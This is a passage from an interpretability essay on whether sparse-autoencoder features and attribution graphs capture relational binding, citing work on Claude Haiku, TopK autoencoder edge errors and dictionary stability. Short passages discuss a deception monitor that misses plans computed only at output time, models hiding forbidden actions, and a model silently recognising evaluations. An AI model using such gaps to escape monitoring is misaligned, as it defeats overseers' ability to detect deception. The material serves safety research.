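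Kamath and colleagues describe a case in which the edge between two features is itself a relation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for 'The opposite of "small" is' with "grand" (big). An earlier attribution graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features, and the researchers used a new method to trace these edges to a limited set of attention heads. When they weakened the "opposite" features on the query side of those heads, Haiku predicted synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

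The step from "small" to "large" is an edge in the circuit, but the model also needs an "opposite" feature to select that step. It learned in training that large is the opposite of small, whereas it can get which animal is on top only from the text.

### What must differ when the answer differs

Suppose a model reads either "Alice sees Bob" or "Bob sees Alice", followed by the question "Who does the seeing?" Let S stand for all the token vectors after some layer. The remaining layers have fixed weights, so they calculate the output from S alone:

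output = F(S)

If both texts produced the same S, the model would have to give the same answer to both. A model that answers both correctly must therefore have a different S for each text at every layer before the answer.

To see how this works, suppose each name's vector has four numbers, which stand for "Alice", "Bob", "first name" and "second name".

| Sentence | Vector at the first name | Vector at the second name | Sum of the two |
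|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sees Bob | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Bob sees Alice | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

At the question, an attention head gives each name a score of five times its third number. The first name gets 5 and the second gets 0, so softmax gives the first name 99.3% of the attention. The head then averages the names' first two numbers, weighted by attention. The result is (0.993, 0.007) for the first sentence, which means Alice, and (0.007, 0.993) for the second, which means Bob.

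The head has the same weights in both cases, so the answers differ only because the vectors do. If an earlier layer had kept only the sum of the two vectors, no later circuit could have recovered who sees whom.

An attribution graph would have a strong edge from "Alice" to the answer for one sentence and a weak one for the other. But a researcher calculates these edges from the activations and the weights, so the two graphs can differ only if the activations do. A graph can still contain information that a feature list leaves out. If the researcher merges the lists for the two names, both sentences give "Alice", "Bob", "first name" and "second name", and only the edges differ. If the researcher keeps the lists separate, they also differ between the two sentences.

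In this example, the network stores the difference across tokens, but it could also use the features' strengths, role-specific directions, or a non-linear form. As an example of a non-linear form, suppose a vector contains two numbers, each 1 or −1. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean that Alice sees Bob, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean that Bob sees Alice. Neither number alone gives any information about who sees whom, and no threshold on a weighted sum of the two separates the sentences. Their product does separate them, because it is 1 for the first sentence and −1 for the second.

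A feature list could contain both numbers exactly without any entry that means "Alice sees Bob". The circuits reply is most persuasive here, because what the numbers mean depends on the computation that uses them. The summary vectors that Huang and colleagues studied in vision transformers may be a real example, since quadratic probes recovered much more binding information from them than linear probes did.

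The information argument therefore rules out the strongest version of the fourth premise. Circuits can read or compute a relation, but the activations must already contain whatever distinguishes one scene from the other. This requirement is easy to meet. A transformer meets it before the first layer, because the two descriptions order their words differently, and a copy of the text would also meet it without explaining anything about the model.

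### Relations computed only when needed

The defender's best answer is that the stored difference doesn't have to encode the relation. If ten objects stand in a row, they form 45 pairs, and in each pair one object is left of the other. A network could store those 45 facts, or store ten positions and compare two of them when a question requires it. With only the positions stored, no activation would represent that the lamp is left of the chair until the network compared their positions.

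Haiku's answer to whether a banana is yellow fits this account, because the heads compare "banana" directly with the colour in the question. A feature for the result appears only after the comparison. The "plausible properties of things" feature was active only for the yellow question, and the "discordant statements" feature only for the red one.

Increasing the output of just one of these heads was enough to flip the answer, and increasing several strengthened the effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. Similarly, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 without multiplying.

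Waiting also makes practical sense, because a model processes text from left to right and the earlier text usually doesn't show which of many possible relations a later question will concern.

But models do compute some relations early. Dawlah and colleagues' probes on the last token of a sentence could identify who was acting, at least for noun pairs in their training data. Haiku marked "Sally" as an aunt's or uncle's name before it needed to repeat the name. So models probably compute some relations in advance and others on demand.

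To test whether the model stores the relation or works it out when asked, an experimenter could swap activations after it has read "Alice sees Bob" but before it reads the question. If a swap at the names reverses the answer and one at the full stop doesn't, the model is probably using the names' vectors when it answers. The opposite result would suggest that it had stored the relation at the full stop. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments are closer to the first result, since swapping identifiers at the names or the countries reversed which name the model paired with which country.

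If a network computes a relation only when it needs it, this answers the charge that feature lists miss something the network has already worked out, but it also makes the lists less useful for monitoring. Suppose a monitor looks for signs that a model plans to deceive its user. If the model combines "user", "plan" and "deceive" only as it chooses its words, no earlier list will contain the plan, however good the dictionary. The monitor would have to predict what the circuits will do with those features.

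### How accurate the edges are

If circuits carry the relations, the edges in a feature graph have to be right. An early reason for doubt came from Bushnaq (2024), who estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting a leading sparse autoencoder at one layer made a language model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Studying circuits requires autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

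Li (November 2026) tested the edges directly in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. The paper mostly concerns TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k latents with the highest positive scores. Li set one latent to zero at one layer of a small language model and measured how the latents at the next layer changed. An attribution graph predicts this change from derivatives calculated before the intervention. The prediction assumes that the next layer's autoencoder will keep the same latents as before.

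An invented example shows why this can fail. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two latents with the highest scores, and the top three scores are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.49. An intervention lowers the second score to 0.48. The autoencoder now drops the second latent, whose strength falls from 0.50 to 0, and keeps the third, whose strength rises from 0 to 0.49. The graph predicts only that the second latent will weaken slightly.

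In five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for models with 70 and 160 million parameters, zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer kept in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change on average. Li measured the graph's error relative to the size of the true change, so 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. The median error for the main pair was 0.739.

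Li then corrected the prediction by adding the predicted changes to all the scores and selecting the top k again. This reduced the median error to 0.121. But when Li wrote the predicted latents back into the model, the corrected version was worse at predicting the model's behaviour.

The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and the measure was how far the intervention shifted the model's preference for the correct verb form. The mean error in predicting this shift was 0.285 for the corrected graph, 0.146 for the usual one, and 0.237 for a prediction of no change.

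Li traces this to the latents that enter and leave the active set. Together, they represent a change in the activation that is typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change. A change in the autoencoder's reconstruction error cancels the excess. Many of the changes in a TopK graph therefore come from the autoencoder's cutoff rather than from anything the model does.

This is a serious problem when comparing the graph for "the duck is on the capybara" with the graph for its reverse. Some nodes and edges will differ because a latent narrowly missed the cutoff in one sentence, and the reader may mistake these differences for the relation. The problem is smaller for autoencoders without such a cutoff. One that keeps every positive score had a median error of 0.075.

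Errors also build up over several steps, and a binding circuit usually needs more than one. When Li predicted the effect of an intervention two layers later through the latents in between, the error was 0.884 with the usual graph and 0.999 with the corrected one. A derivative taken directly through both layers, bypassing those latents, gave an error of 0.053. This suggests that the model's own computation was fairly smooth and that most of the error came from translating it into latents halfway.

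These results don't show that the edges between tokens are wrong, because Li changed one token's vector and measured the effect at that same token, while holding the other tokens fixed. Binding mostly depends on edges between tokens, which attention carries. The models were also very small, and Li tested the effect on behaviour with only one task and one pair of autoencoders.

Kamath and colleagues chose a method similar to the one Li tested. Their autoencoders only estimate which features are active, whereas a transcoder's encoder is part of a replacement for the model. They had also tried graphs that replace more of the model, but errors accumulated across the layers until error nodes dominated. Their interventions on Haiku are better evidence than the graphs alone, because the researchers ran the model itself and observed its answer.

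### One graph for each prompt

An attribution graph describes what happened on one prompt. Using a separate graph for each pair of animals would have the same weakness as using a conjunctive feature for each pair, because the graphs would not cover pairs that nobody had graphed. To explain binding, the circuits reply needs a rule that works for all pairs.

Researchers could test for such a rule by swapping the two animals' nodes in the graph for "the duck is on the capybara" and checking whether the result matches the graph for the reversed sentence. If it does, and the model uses the same heads for a heron and a goat, the graphs have probably captured a general mechanism. In the toy network that looks up facts, a matching rule of this kind worked on every test prompt.

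Kamath and colleagues warn that their edges may hold only for the prompt they are studying. They name each head after its role on that prompt, and don't expect that to be its only role. The heads that check the banana's colour also check sums, which is some evidence that they do something more general. Kamath and colleagues think more work is needed to find out which properties these heads can check.

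Another approach starts from the weights, which are the same for every prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, from January 2026, reports that researchers can identify some of a latent's effects without running the model on any text. They first looked for latents whose directions promote a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About 24% of the latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed their test, though these shares depend on thresholds the researchers chose.

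The other latents may still have clear functions. A latent for "second pair" would be useful for binding, but it would fail this test because it does not promote any particular words.

The researchers next looked for latents that influence attention in the following layer. They converted the table of query-key scores for all pairs of latents into simulated attention shares. A latent counted as a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention went to ten keys. It counted as a key hub if the ten queries that attended to it most gave it more than 25% of their attention on average.

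Query specialists and key hubs were both present at every depth in three models. When the researchers deleted a query specialist on a prompt that activated it strongly, attention in the relevant head changed far more than when they deleted a comparable latent that was not a specialist. The median ratio between the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161 across their tests. For key hubs, the median ratio ranged from 9 to 37.

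In the Gemma models, the latents that promoted coherent words generally participated less in attention than the rest. So labelling latents only by the words they promote will tend to miss those that direct attention most strongly, and binding probably depends on such latents. In a related result from May 2026, Anthropic reported that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

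This evidence supports the second premise of the circuits reply, that a feature's effects are part of what it does. But we can't learn from the weights alone that the duck is on top in a particular sentence. A researcher needs both the general rule from the weights and the features active at each token, and has to check that together they predict the model's answer.

### When the dictionary changes

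Leask and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divide activations into different units. In a circuit graph, these units are the nodes. If a dictionary has a latent for "duck on capybara", the relation is a node. If it has only "duck", "capybara" and "on top", the relation must be in the edges. So whether circuits carry the relation depends partly on the dictionary, even though the network is the same.

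Li measured how much of a graph stays the same when the autoencoders are retrained with only their random initialization changed. Matching each latent with at most one latent from the other dictionary reproduced 22% of the whole graph, measured by squared size, while describing each latent as a mixture of several reproduced 57%.

The mixtures did better on the part of the graph that involves the first dictionary's active latents, reproducing 85% of it. This fell to 47% when the second graph kept only its own active latents, as published graphs usually do. Most of the loss came from leaving out latents just below the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while a random tenth recovered 11%.

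Two graphs with very different nodes can describe much of the same computation, but a reader who sees only the active latents may not notice. A claim that the relation is in the edge between two particular latents may no longer hold if the autoencoder is retrained. Retraining would not affect a claim that swapping two words' vectors reverses the model's answer, because that claim does not depend on a dictionary.

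Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers should study a network's own neurons and circuits instead of learned dictionaries. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units. About 90% of these units had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

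Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the numbers depend on the choice of thresholds. If the hypothesis holds, different researchers could at least agree on the nodes. But feed-forward neurons process each token separately, so an account of binding would still have to explain how attention matches one token with another.

There is also no agreed definition of a circuit. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a LessWrong essay, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that what seem like details, such as how to separate one circuit from the rest of the network, are the main source of confusion. For binding, it matters whether the circuit includes only the head that matches "second pair" with "second pair", or also the earlier layers that wrote those features. The head alone doesn't explain why the model put Bob and Thailand in the same pair.

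### How research priorities have moved

Some of the largest research teams now put less effort into complete circuit explanations. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems on the way to safe advanced AI. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

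Lindsey's reasons for the shift include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, such as cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Another is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less. These reasons concern safety work, not whether circuits can explain binding.

Current tools differ in whether they can express a relation. In October 2026, Anthropic presented the J++ lens, an improved version of the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens averages its estimates over many token positions, some of them very noisy. The J++ lens groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results, and it finds the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably. But it still produces lists of words, so the binding critique applies to it too.

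Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to write the description and another to rebuild the activation from it. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output.

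A sentence can state that the duck is on the capybara, which an unordered list of single concepts cannot do, but it may be wrong. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation. If swapping the two animals changes the activation only slightly, a description with the animals reversed may score almost as well as the correct one. The method also describes one activation at a time, so it could miss a relation that the model has stored across several tokens or has not yet computed.
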